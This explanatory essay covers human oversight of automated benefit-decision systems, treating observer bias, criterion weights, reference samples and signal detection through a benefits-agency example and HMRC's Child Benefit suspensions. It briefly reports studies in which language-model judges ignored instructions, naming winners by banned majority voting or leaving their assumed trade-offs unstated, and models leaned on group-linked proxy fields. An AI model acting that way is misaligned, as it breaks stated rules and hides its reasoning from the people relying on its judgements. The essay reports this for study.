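# Overseeing automated decisions through imperfect or biased reports

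## The overseer, the automated system and the observer between them

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people watch how a computer system makes or recommends decisions and step in when it goes wrong. Governments, hospitals, banks and employers use such systems to score risks and sort applications, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the high-risk ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and intervenes. The paper treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence warrants a step, and warns that monitoring gets worse when the cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems.

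An overseer responsible for tens of thousands of automated decisions cannot review them all herself. She has to judge the system mostly from other people's reports or another machine's output, which can contain random errors, leave things out or be biased.

### A benefits agency and its complaints unit

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that gives each claim a risk score and flags those above a set level as suspicious. A caseworker then stops the payment, asks the claimant for evidence, and refuses the claim if the evidence does not satisfy him. The official responsible for the software does not see the claims. Each quarter, the agency's complaints unit sends her a report on how the software has performed.

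The software is the scored system because it is what the agency evaluates. The official is the overseer because she can change the criteria for judging the software, reverse its decisions or stop it. The complaints unit is the observer, and its quarterly return is a report. A fourth party, the developer, built the software and will react to how the agency evaluates it.

The official and the caseworker both supervise the software in some sense, but their roles differ. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a "gate" if the process can produce no decision without that person, and a "switch" if it runs by default and the person can only redirect it. The caseworker is a gate, since no payment stops until he acts. The official is a slow switch. The decisions in a quarterly return have already taken effect by the time it reaches her, so she can mainly affect future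 ones.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, has used an automated tool since 2021 to catch false claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes the tool as still in use and still controversial. The department is also testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. In a written answer in October 2026, the department said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both can be true, because a model can choose which claims staff review while staff decide what happens next.

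The closest real counterpart to the example comes from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants after a match with Home Office flight data suggested that they might have left the country. The public spending watchdog's report, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026), states that as of April 2026 HMRC had found 59% of these claimants eligible and 38% ineligible, with the rest still open. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend the payments, so the data match corresponds to the flag in the example.

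### Two ways for a flag to be wrong

A false positive is a flag on a proper claim, and a false negative is an improper claim that the software lets through. A wrongful refusal occurs when the agency refuses or stops a proper claim because of a false positive. Claimants complain about wrongful refusals, but nobody complains about a false negative because the claimant keeps getting paid. A complaints unit therefore learns something about false positives and almost nothing about false negatives.

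The same number of false positives can look small or large depending on the denominator. Before the rollout, HMRC correctly estimated that its enquiries would affect eligible claimants amounting to less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients. About 14,000 of the people whose payments it suspended turned out to be eligible, or had their payments restored after a check of employment records. That is about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families on the benefit, but 59% of everyone suspended. An overseer needs both figures to see that the flags were often wrong but affected a small share of families. IBTimes UK cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of Universal Credit reviews found a payment error.

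### Who reports, and how each goes wrong

The complaints unit is one possible observer among several. Each kind has a typical fault.

- Caseworkers know the flagged claims well but rarely see the claims that the software passed, and some will agree with a flag merely because the software raised it (automation bias).
- Complainants describe real injuries, but only people who notice the error and have the time and confidence to object come forward.
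- Vendors choose which results to show; Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, count selective disclosure among the practices by which AI laboratories distort published rankings.
- Auditors arrive late and often depend on the records of the body under audit, as the National Audit Office did when it built its outcome figures on HMRC data that nobody had audited.
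- AI judges, which are models that score another system's output, can give different scores to the same work, and Haupt and colleagues list this variation as a source of noise.

Complaints were a poor source of information at HMRC. Calls from affected claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, and their share of active enquiries rose from 4% in mid-September to 19% in early November. These calls alerted HMRC to the problem in mid-October. The number of complaints about Child Benefit did not rise at all, so an official who saw only that figure would have had no reason to act. The figure covered every claim in the country, and the suspensions had reached about one family in 300, so even a large increase in complaints from those families might not have shown in the total. Compensation was no better a guide, since HMRC had paid it to 51 people by April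 2026.

### What the overseer can do

The official in the example can act in five ways. She can reweight the criteria the agency uses to judge the software, so that one result counts more and another counts less. She can reverse a single decision. She can change the flagging threshold, which is the risk score at which the software flags a claim. Raising it gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. She can also commission an audit or suspend the software.

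Between October 2025 and March 2026, HMRC used some version of every option except reweighting. It restored 5,327 payments after checking employment records, and at the end of October it stopped opening new enquiries. An internal audit followed in December. When enquiries resumed in March 2026, HMRC first removed people with evidence of continuing work in Britain, which made it harder for a match alone to trigger an enquiry. Reweighting was still only a recommendation in June 2026, when the National Audit Office urged HMRC to include claimants' experience alongside compliance in its performance measures.

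The levers require different evidence. To reverse one decision, the official needs good evidence about one claim, and a single complaint with payslips may be enough. To move the threshold or suspend the software, she needs to know about all the claims, including those nobody complained about. A mistake would also do more damage, since suspending a system that works would lose the savings it produces. HMRC estimated savings of £60 million from its first rollout, against the £128 million it had assumed for the year, partly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned.

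### Noise and bias

A criterion is one respect in which the official judges the software. She has two criteria, the accuracy of its flags and how well it avoids wrongful refusals. In the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the watchdog's head, Gareth Davies, said HMRC had missed the balance between detecting fraud and error and managing the impact on claimants. Her two criteria match the two sides of that balance.

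For each criterion the software has a true score, which the official never sees, and a reported score, which she does. The gap has two parts:

reported score = true score + bias + noise

The overseer can reduce noise, which varies at random from one report to the next, by averaging many reports. Averaging reports from the same observer doesn't remove bias, because bias shifts them in the same direction.

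HMRC's own progress figures show how reports can be biased. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), sent the House of Commons Treasury Committee a monthly table of closed cases. The share found ineligible was 8% in both November and December 2025, then rose to 27% in January and 41% in February, and had settled at 39% by July. Chance cannot explain the low early figures, because HMRC had closed 13,800 cases by December, enough to reduce the random error in a figure of 8% to around a fifth of a percentage point. The figures were low because eligible claimants' cases tended to be closed sooner. These claimants could clear their names by telephone or through an automatic check, while the National Audit Office found that HMRC had completed only 10% of the ineligible cases by the end of December. Averaging the November and December figures would not have removed this bias, since both were 8%.

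### The figures of the example

The official's two criteria have these values, which the later calculations use.

| Criterion | Value weight | Variance of true score | Noise variance | Variance of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of flags | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals avoided | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Higher scores are better on both criteria. Before reading anything, the official expects such software to score zero, and a variance of 1 means that true scores typically differ from zero by about one unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, the true scores, the noise and the bias are independent, and the noise and the bias both average zero.

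The complaints unit copies its line on the accuracy of flags from closed case files, so that line has little noise and, by assumption, no bias. The HMRC table is a reminder that case files can also be biased if the agency closes the easy cases first. The unit's line on wrongful refusals depends on who happens to complain. Its bias on that criterion is a fixed number, but the official does not know it. The bias variance of 1.0 expresses how large the bias might be in either direction. If she knew the bias, she would subtract it. If she averages four quarterly returns while the software stays the same, the noise variance on wrongful refusals falls from 1.0 to 0.25, but the bias variance remains 1.0.

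### What a criterion is worth and what its report is worth

The value weight is how much a criterion would matter to the official if she could observe it perfectly. The working weight is how much weight she gives the reported score after allowing for the quality of the report. A criterion can deserve a high value weight but a low working weight, so a low working weight does not mean the criterion is unimportant.

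A calculation shows why she needs both. Suppose the software's true scores are +1 for accuracy and −1 for refusals avoided. Its worth to her is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, slightly better than she expected. Now suppose that few of the people wrongly refused complain, so the unit's report scores refusals avoided one point too high, and that the report has no noise. The report then gives scores of +1 and 0. If she applies her value weights to these scores, she gets 0.6, three times the true figure, and the whole error comes from the criterion on which the software is doing badly.

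The same difficulty appears in work on AI judges. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared ways of combining a judge's scores on several criteria, and found that the importance weights supplied with a benchmark did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no better in two more. A weight multiplies a difference in scores, so its effect depends on the size of that difference as well as on the importance it encodes. The supplied weights still helped in the other four settings, so the result is only a caution against relying on them. The paper also tried weights learned from data, which need labelled examples and tend to overfit. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), on AI agents that write code, keeps the criteria and refits only their weights. It deliberately disturbs the judge's scores and looks for the weights whose rankings still agree best with the actual outcomes.

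### Estimating and steering

So far the weights have served only to estimate how good the software is. Once the developer learns of them, they also act as incentives. If the agency writes the weights into the vendor's contract and pays by the resulting score, they steer the vendor's effort, whether or not the official intended this. Haupt and colleagues find the same distinction in the literature on AI benchmarks, where some researchers study tests as measuring instruments and others study them as incentive systems.

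The best weight to put on data when interpreting it can differ from the best weight to announce. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who relies on data that people can manipulate, such as a bank that lends on credit scores. In their illustration, a weight of 1 on the data would be right if nobody reacted to it. Because people do react, a bank that re-estimates the weight after each reaction settles at 0.7. It would do better to commit to about 0.6, since a weaker reward draws less manipulation and leaves the data more informative. The data produced under the 0.6 rule would then justify a weight of 0.75, so the bank has to resist the temptation to switch.

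Frankel and Kartik assume that all the effort is gaming, whereas Haupt and colleagues assume that it makes the system better. Under the second assumption, the weight to publish depends on how easily the developer can improve on a criterion and how much it dislikes the risk that real improvement will not show up in the score, neither of which belongs in an estimate. A vendor that can easily cut wrongful refusals should face a higher published weight on them than one that cannot, even though the complaints unit's reports are equally poor for both.

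Something similar happens even in a developer's own training software, where no strategy is involved. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compared training a model with errors weighted by how serious they are to the user against training it without those weights and applying them afterwards. The second method did better on average on the measure that the first was trained to optimize, so the weights that express what the user cares about were not the best ones to train with. One application was reading chest X-rays, where the advantage was smallest for one of the diagnoses.

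When reports are precise and improvement is easy, the published weight in Haupt and colleagues' model and the working weight both come close to the value weight, so the gap between the two jobs narrows. In the benefits agency, the accuracy of flags may come near that case. Wrongful refusals do not, and for them the official may need one weight for reading the returns and another for the vendor's contract.

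## Deciding what each criterion is worth before reading the reports

The official's weight for reading the returns and her weight for the vendor's contract both start from her value weights. The example has so far used given values of 0.6 for the accuracy of flags and 0.4 for wrongful refusals avoided. In practice she has to work these out, and she can get them wrong before any report reaches her.

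### Finding the weights

The quickest method is direct allocation, in which the official divides 100 points between the criteria. Giving more points to one leaves fewer for the other, so she cannot call everything very important. But "accuracy matters more" has no definite meaning until she says how much accuracy she is comparing with how many refusals.

A colleague can get her to state her weights through a pairwise trade-off, by asking how large a gain on refusals avoided would make up for losing two units of accuracy. If she answers three units, the two changes are worth the same to her, so the accuracy weight times 2 equals the refusals weight times 3. If the weights sum to 1, accuracy gets 0.6 and refusals avoided gets 0.4. She will probably find the question easier if the colleague puts it in numbers of claimants.

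She can also infer the weights from her own past judgements by fitting a regression that predicts her overall verdicts from her scores on each criterion. Psychologists have called this bootstrapping. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies in which such a model of a judge predicted outcomes better than the judge did. In one, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and each judge's model was more accurate than the judge. The usual explanation is that the model applies the judge's policy without the day-to-day inconsistency.

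The method recovers the official's priorities only if she adds the criteria up. Suppose she approves of the software only when both criteria are good, and cares about them equally. Of the 40 past verdicts in her files, both criteria were good in 12, only refusals in 12, only accuracy in 4, and neither in 12. An ordinary regression on these verdicts gives accuracy a coefficient of 0.67 and refusals 0.33. Accuracy looks twice as important because the files contain few cases in which she rejected the software despite good accuracy.

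Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that a lopsided sample can produce a false difference of this kind, and can even reverse the order of two criteria that do differ in importance. The proof doesn't establish how common this error is, but their data suggest that real evaluators often depart from simple addition. In 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, one extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the paper's other scores were low and by about 1.2 when they were high. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, they compared linear regression with a method that assumes only that a better criterion score never lowers the overall rating. The second method cut the error in predicting ratings by 8% to 12%, but it cut their estimate of the error in the inferred preferences by 54% to 69%. A regression can therefore predict an evaluator's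 ratings fairly well but misdescribe what she cares about.

The official can test for this by asking whether very accurate flags could make up for a terrible record on refusals. If they could not, she needs a minimum score on refusals as well as a weight. The running example assumes she accepts the trade-off.

### Fixing them before the results arrive

Suppose the vendor offers a new version of the software. The old version scores +1 on accuracy and −1 on refusals avoided, and the new one scores −1 and +1. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for refusals avoided, the old version wins by 0.2 to −0.2. If the weights are swapped, the new version wins by the same margin. Both sets of weights are defensible, so an official who has already seen the scores can pick the set that favors the version she prefers, perhaps without noticing. Recording and dating the weights before the scores arrive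 prevents this.

AI judges make the same choice without disclosing it. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for cases where the judge names a winner although the rubric doesn't specify how to trade one criterion against another. They gave six language models exact results on five pass-or-fail criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The instructions banned majority voting across criteria and making up weights. The models got every clear case right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases in which the criteria conflicted. Whenever a model picked the same response after the order was swapped, that response had won on more criteria, which matches the banned majority rule.

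A more capable judge follows a stated rule better, but someone still has to give it the weights for each criterion. With reasoning switched on, the models that Pan and colleagues tested broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. When the rubric left the trade-offs open and the judge had to read the responses themselves, however, one reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, failed to state its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

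If the official is unsure of the exact weights, she can use a method proposed by Pan and colleagues: declare a range of acceptable weights and accept a verdict only if every weighting in the range supports it. The old version of the software wins whenever accuracy has a weight above 0.5, so a range of 0.55 to 0.65 produces a verdict, but a range of 0.45 to 0.65 does not. In the second case, she can narrow the range if she records the extra assumption. Narrowing can make verdicts less reliable. In one set of human ratings, added assumptions about the trade-offs settled another 2.5% of comparisons, but 3.9% of these new verdicts went against the rater's own overall judgement, compared with 0.9% where one response was at least as good on every criterion.

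### Nominal and effective weights

The weight written in the record is the nominal weight. A criterion's effective weight is its influence on differences in the total, which depends on how widely its scores vary. Suppose two criteria each have a nominal weight of 0.5, and their scores have standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of 10 and 2. A typical difference on the first moves the total by 5 points and a typical difference on the second moves it by 1, so the first has about five times as much influence. Measured by variance, which squares these figures, the ratio is 25 to 1.

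Dawes gives an example from graduate admissions, where serious applicants had test scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0. One applicant has 750 and 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Adding the two numbers for each applicant puts the first ahead by 69.6 points, and the difference in grades reduces that lead by only 0.4 points.

The official can correct this by standardising the scores before applying the weights. For each criterion, she subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives every criterion a spread of 1. She should take the averages and spreads from a fixed comparison group, such as earlier years or similar systems, and record them with the weights. If she recalculated them for every batch, the software's total could change merely because the comparison group had changed. Recalculating would also magnify trivial differences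 on any criterion where the candidates were nearly identical, so that they counted as much as substantial ones.

Errors in the reports add to the spread too. Before the official reads a return, her uncertainty about the reported score has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for accuracy and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for refusals avoided. Multiplying the standard deviations by her value weights gives 0.67 and 0.69. Refusals avoided would therefore affect the total slightly more than accuracy, even though it has the lower value weight and two-thirds of the variance in its reported score is error. Standardising the reported scores shrinks the excess spread but does not distinguish error from real differences, so she has to discount poor reports separately.

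Standardisation also fails to equalise influence when some criteria overlap. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) points out that a criterion that correlates strongly with the others contributes more to the variance of the total, even when all the weights and spreads are equal. If three standardised criteria have equal weights, and two of them have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the third, the overlapping pair accounts for 78% of the variance in the total, instead of the 67% it would have with equal influence. The official's two criteria don't have this problem, because two standardised criteria with equal weights always contribute equally. If she added a third, such as refusals overturned on appeal, she would partly be counting wrongful refusals twice.

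*Ratings and rankings* (2011) measured the gap between the importance that compilers of published rankings intended for each component and the importance it had in practice. The gap was 0.42 and 0.36 for two well-known university rankings. For the Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of health, education and income, it was 0.63 in the 2009 version and 0.02 in the 2010 version, so a change of design can nearly close the gap. But in most of the cases the paper examined, changing the nominal weights alone could not have produced the intended importance.

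### Comparing the weights with other people's

Vendors often supply default weights with their products, and these may not match users' priorities. Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each of five chapters, 35 criteria in all. They compared the average answers with the default weights of RubiSCoT, an AI system that grades theses. The two differed by an average of 4.3 percentage points per criterion. The largest gap was for how well the introduction places the thesis in its academic field, where RubiSCoT's default weight was 16 points higher than the supervisors' average.

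Correcting the weights made almost no difference to the grades. Gursahaney and colleagues ran the AI grader on 80 German-language theses with its default weights and with four sets of weights from the survey. With the defaults, its chapter scores deviated from the human supervisors' scores by 11.18% on average. The best alternative, which used separate weights for four types of degree, reduced this to 10.85%, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.458). One alternative did slightly worse than the defaults. When two supervisors graded the same thesis, their scores differed by only 4.44%.

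The most likely reason is that the AI grader and the supervisors gave different scores on the criteria. When Pan and colleagues replaced human raters' criterion scores with the average scores of their peers and kept the decision rule the same, disagreement with the rater's own verdict rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Another possible reason is that the scores on different criteria were close together. If a grader gives 80 for one criterion and 82 for another, moving 16 percentage points of weight between them changes the total by only 0.32 points. Gursahaney and colleagues leave open whether their criterion scores varied too little for the weights to matter. The supervisors who answered their anonymous survey were also not necessarily the ones who had graded the theses, and people do not always grade by the weights they report. The study is good evidence against expecting new weights to fix poor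 scores, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the supervisors' weights were right.

Experts don't always choose sensible weights either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 expert-written rubrics for judging the work of AI agents. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the researchers checked whether criteria with more votes also had more weight. In the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the average rank correlation was only +0.195, on a scale from −1 to +1. In 10 of them it was negative, meaning that criteria with fewer votes tended to have more weight.

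However, the panel was five expert personas generated by a language model, GPT-5.5, so the result shows experts disagreeing with a model, not with other experts. With only five votes, the scale is also coarse. On average, 83.5% of the weight still went to criteria that a majority of the panel called essential.

Aich and colleagues also moved weight from essential to inessential criteria without changing the wording, and 16 of their 17 general measures of rubric quality did not change. Someone who proofreads the criteria will probably miss bad weights too, because the wording can be fine when the weights are wrong. The official could instead ask a colleague, or someone who represents claimants, to rank the criteria by importance without seeing her weights.

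### Whether a system applies the weights

If the official uses a language model to combine the scores into one judgement, the model may apply different weights from hers, as did the judges that used majority voting despite the ban. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) measured how much weight models gave to particular fields when the models had to work out the weights themselves.

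The task was to decide which of two simulated patients should have priority. Some fields always predicted a patient's risk. Others, the proxies, varied with membership of a hidden group, and the researchers controlled how strongly they predicted risk. The researchers changed one patient's proxy values to what they would have been in the other group, held everything else fixed, and measured how much this changed the language model's probability of choosing that patient. They compared this change with the change under the true scoring rule and under a statistical model fitted to the same 80 labelled examples the language model was given.

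When the proxies predicted nothing, the statistical model's choices did not move on average, but the four language models' choices moved by 21 to 29 percentage points. As the researchers made the proxies more predictive, the statistical model's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points, while the language models' reliance hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices moved by 24 points when they should not have moved at all, and by 21 when they should have moved by 23. An audit that recorded only the size of the effect would have missed the difference between these two cases. Checking how often the models ranked patients correctly would not have exposed the problem either, because accuracy and reliance often changed separately.

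The format of a field also affected how much the models relied on it. Wu and Xiao presented the same uninformative categories either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. All four models relied more on the numbered levels, although for DeepSeek the difference could have been due to chance. If a complaints unit grades its cases from level 1 to level 4, an AI system that summarises its returns could likewise rely more on those grades.

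Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model tested with the weights stated in the prompt, applied them and its reliance on the proxies fell to zero, so these results do not show that models disobey stated weights. The official should state her weights explicitly or, better still, have the model score each criterion separately and calculate the total in a spreadsheet. If the model must produce the total, she can use Wu and Xiao's method to check it by raising the refusals score by one unit, leaving everything else unchanged, and confirming that the total rises by 0.4.

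### Equal weights or elicited ones

Equal weights often do well, so deciding what each criterion is worth may seem unnecessary. Dawes tried to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate its graduate students, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. Regression weights, tested on students not used to fit them, gave a correlation of 0.38 with the later ratings. Standardising the three measures and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison.

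Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to look at and knowing which direction is better, but bad at combining the information. With equal weights, people still make those choices but don't have to judge how much each criterion should count. Equal weights also aren't estimated from data, so a small sample can't distort them. By his account, regression weights predict new cases better than equal weights only when there are at least 15 or 20 observations per predictor. An official with two criteria and four returns a year would need about eight years of data.

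The Oregon result applies only partly to the official's task, though, because Dawes was predicting an outcome that he could later observe, so he could check which weights did best. The official can't observe any later outcome that would show how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with an inaccurate flag. Her value weights are a judgement about that, whether she chooses 50–50 or 60–40.

How much the choice of weights matters depends on how often the criteria conflict. If true scores follow a bell curve with the variances in the example, totals with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have a correlation of 0.98 with equally weighted totals, and the two methods would rank only about 6% of random pairs of systems differently. They disagree only when one system is better on accuracy and the other on refusals, and they rank about one in eight of those pairs differently. A change of flagging threshold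 usually presents the official with this kind of choice.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) reports that most AI judges that score against a rubric use equal weights, and objects that this treats every criterion as equally reliable. That is a reason to adjust the working weights but not the value weights. An official who can answer the trade-off question should use her answer to set the value weights, because it contains information about the hard cases that equal weights discard. If her answers change from week to week, or if she and her colleagues cannot agree, equal weights on standardised scores are a sound fallback, as long as she records them as a choice.

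## Measuring how far the observer's reports can be trusted

So far we have assumed that the quality of the complaints unit's reports is known. In practice the official has to measure it, and she can't do so from the returns alone, because a return that is one point too high looks exactly like an accurate return on better software. She needs someone to recheck some of the same cases using a more reliable method than the unit's.

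### Drawing and re-examining a reference sample

These re-examined cases are the reference sample. The official can produce one in five steps.

1. She lists every case that the criterion covers. For wrongful refusals, this means all refused claims, including those of people who never complained. For the accuracy of flags, it means all claims, including the ones the software passed, because that is where the false negatives are.
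2. She draws cases from the list at random, with a separate draw for each group of claimants that she wants to compare.
3. She gives the cases to reviewers who can interview the claimant and see the original documents, but not the unit's reports.
4. For each case, she subtracts the reviewers' score from the unit's score.
5. For each criterion and each group, she calculates the average of these differences, which estimates the unit's bias, and their standard deviation, which estimates its noise.

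The reviewers must not see the unit's reports, because they might drift towards agreeing with them and make the unit look better than it is. Medical researchers take the same precaution when evaluating diagnostic tests. *Prediction of pre-eclampsia*, a protocol for reviewing such evaluations, counts the blinding as adequate only if the people reading each test did not know the result of the other. It also requires that at least 90% of the women tested had their diagnosis verified.

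The 90% rule matters at the agency too. The hardest claimants to re-examine are those who have moved or stopped answering letters, and the agency may have refused some of them for that reason. If the reviewers drop these cases, the sample is no longer random, so the official should record how many cases the reviewers could not complete. *STARD 2015*, the reporting standard for studies of medical tests, covers missing cases like these. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, STARD's 30 items include how the researchers handled missing data and applied the reference method, whether the readers were blinded, and the confidence intervals.

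Suppose the unit scores individual cases on the same scale as its returns. The reviewers re-examine 100 refused claims, and the unit's scores for refusals avoided turn out to be 0.6 higher than theirs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases:

1.0 / √100 = 0.1

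A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 0.2, so the bias probably lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The official can subtract 0.6 from the unit's scores. The variance of her uncertainty about the bias has fallen from 1.0 to about 0.01, so she can give the corrected reports more weight.

The sample gives a proportionally less precise estimate of the noise. With 100 cases, an estimated standard deviation of 1.0 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.88 to 1.16. This standard deviation applies to single cases, and a report that averages many cases will contain less noise.

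To halve the margin on the bias to 0.1, the official needs 400 cases, four times as many as she has. If only 20 of her 100 cases came from a minority group, the margin for that group would be 0.44, so she draws cases separately from each group. Even with 100 cases from each of two groups, the margin on the difference between their biases is 0.28, because both averages are uncertain.

These margins assume that the errors in different cases are independent. If a new clerk misread the rules for a whole quarter, 100 cases from that quarter would share the mistake, and the official would mistake a temporary error for a permanent one. Spreading the sample over several quarters reduces this risk.

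A high correlation between the unit's scores and the reviewers' scores doesn't show that the average difference between them is small. If the unit scored every case exactly one point higher than the reviewers did, the correlation would still be perfect.

### Selective reporting

A random draw matters most for wrongful refusals, because the unit hears only from people who complain. If the agency wrongly refuses claims in two groups, and people in group B are less likely to complain, the unit will hear about a smaller share of group B's wrongful refusals.

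| Group | Wrongful refusals | Share leading to a complaint | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | one half | 5 |
| B | 20 | one fifth | 4 |

Group B has twice as many wrongful refusals as group A, but the unit reports five complaints from group A and four from group B, which makes group A appear to have the bigger problem. Waiting for more data does not help, since four identical quarters would give 20 complaints from group A and 16 from group B.

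An official who doubts these figures might ask reviewers to re-check the nine complaints. If all nine are justified, the unit has made no mistake in any case it reported, but the order of the two groups is still wrong. Re-checking measures how many complaints are justified, while the reversal comes from the share of wrongful refusals that lead to a complaint. The unit's files don't show that share, because the 21 people who did not complain are missing from them. Five justified complaints could come from five wrongful refusals if everyone complained, or from 50 if one person in ten did.

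Researchers who study medical tests call this verification bias. *Reference Values for the Six-Minute Walk Test in Healthy Children and Adolescents* describes it as a risk when doctors give the reference test mainly to patients who have already tested positive, which happens more often when the reference test is invasive. HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries had the same limitation because HMRC opened them only for people the flight data had flagged. The results therefore measure how often a match was wrong, but not how many ineligible claimants the flight data missed.

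Suppose that each group had 200 refusals in the quarter, and the official has a random sample of 100 from each re-examined. On average, the reviewers will find five wrongful refusals in group A and ten in group B, and they will find more in group B about 95% of the time. The sample also lets her estimate the share of each group's wrongful refusals that the unit hears about. If she knew those shares exactly, she could divide each group's complaints by its share to get the true number of wrongful refusals, which is 5 / 0.5 = 10 for group A and 4 / 0.2 = 20 for group B. Her estimates will be rough, because each is based on a handful of wrongful refusals, and they will go out of date if the agency changes how people complain.

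The same problem affects public catalogues of AI failures, which draw on news stories and voluntary submissions. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, calls them "essential but selective" because they contain only events visible enough for someone to report. A rise in entries could mean more failures or more attention to them.

### Yes-or-no reports

Many reports contain no score. A caseworker or auditor reviewing a refusal says only whether it was wrong. The official can still compare these answers with the reference sample using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide from uncertain evidence.

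Each refusal leads to one of four outcomes. If the refusal was wrongful, the observer either reports it as wrong, which is a hit, or does not report it, which is a miss. If the refusal was proper, reporting it is a false alarm and not reporting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of wrongful refusals reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of proper refusals reported. In the complaints example, the unit's hit rate was 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

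Suppose two auditors each examine 100 wrongful and 100 proper refusals. Ana reports 77 of the wrongful refusals and 23 of the proper ones as wrongful, while Ben reports 50 and 7. Ana gets 77% of the cases right and Ben 71.5%. Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for the gap. One is the ability to tell wrongful refusals from proper ones (d′). The other is the decision threshold (c), which is how much evidence the auditor requires before calling a refusal wrongful.

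d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.77) is 0.74 and z(0.07) is −1.48. Both auditors have a d′ of 1.48. Ana's c is 0 and Ben's is 0.74, so they differ only in that Ben demands more evidence. The official should tell him how sure he needs to be rather than train him to read case files better.

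The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Ben misses 27 more wrongful refusals than Ana but raises 16 fewer false alarms. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* describes software that checks pills, where a false alarm may briefly delay the pharmacist but a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. It therefore makes sense for the software to flag pills on weaker evidence. People also adjust their own thresholds. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and of intervening among the influences on how overseers interpret what they see.

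Random samples often contain few wrongful refusals, which makes the hit rate imprecise. If a sample of 100 refusals includes ten wrongful ones and the unit reported five of them, its true hit rate could be from about a quarter to three quarters. If it reported all ten, the formula gives no finite result, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones. It uses a standard correction that adds half a case to the hits and one case to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

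### Judging oversight by the errors people catch

Laws that require human oversight seldom include a way to tell whether it works. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes judging it by how reliably people detect the system's errors. It uses signal detection to separate people's ability to recognize errors from their threshold for reporting them. The paper calls this threshold "response bias", which is different from the bias in a score. Under this proposal, the agency would measure what share of wrongful refusals its staff catch and what share of proper ones they dispute, then look for features of the task, the software or the staff that explain the results.

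The method extends to unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones, but someone must first choose a standard of unfairness. In the example of the two groups of claimants, 5% of the 200 refusals in group A were wrongful, compared with 10% of the 200 in group B. If the standard is the share of refusals that were wrongful, the system treats group B worse. But suppose that 1,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B had made proper claims. The agency then refused 1% of proper claims in each group, so if the standard is the share of proper claims refused, the system treats the groups equally. An auditor who reports unfairness to group B scores a hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second.

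A regulator could use a checklist, asking whether staff have been trained and whether there is a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that an organisation could pass such a checklist without its oversight being effective. The alternative is to test staff by having them monitor the system for a set period and counting the faulty outputs they catch. This gives better evidence but takes money and expertise, and the results may not hold in another setting or after a software update. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using the checklist first and running the test where the checklist results are unclear.

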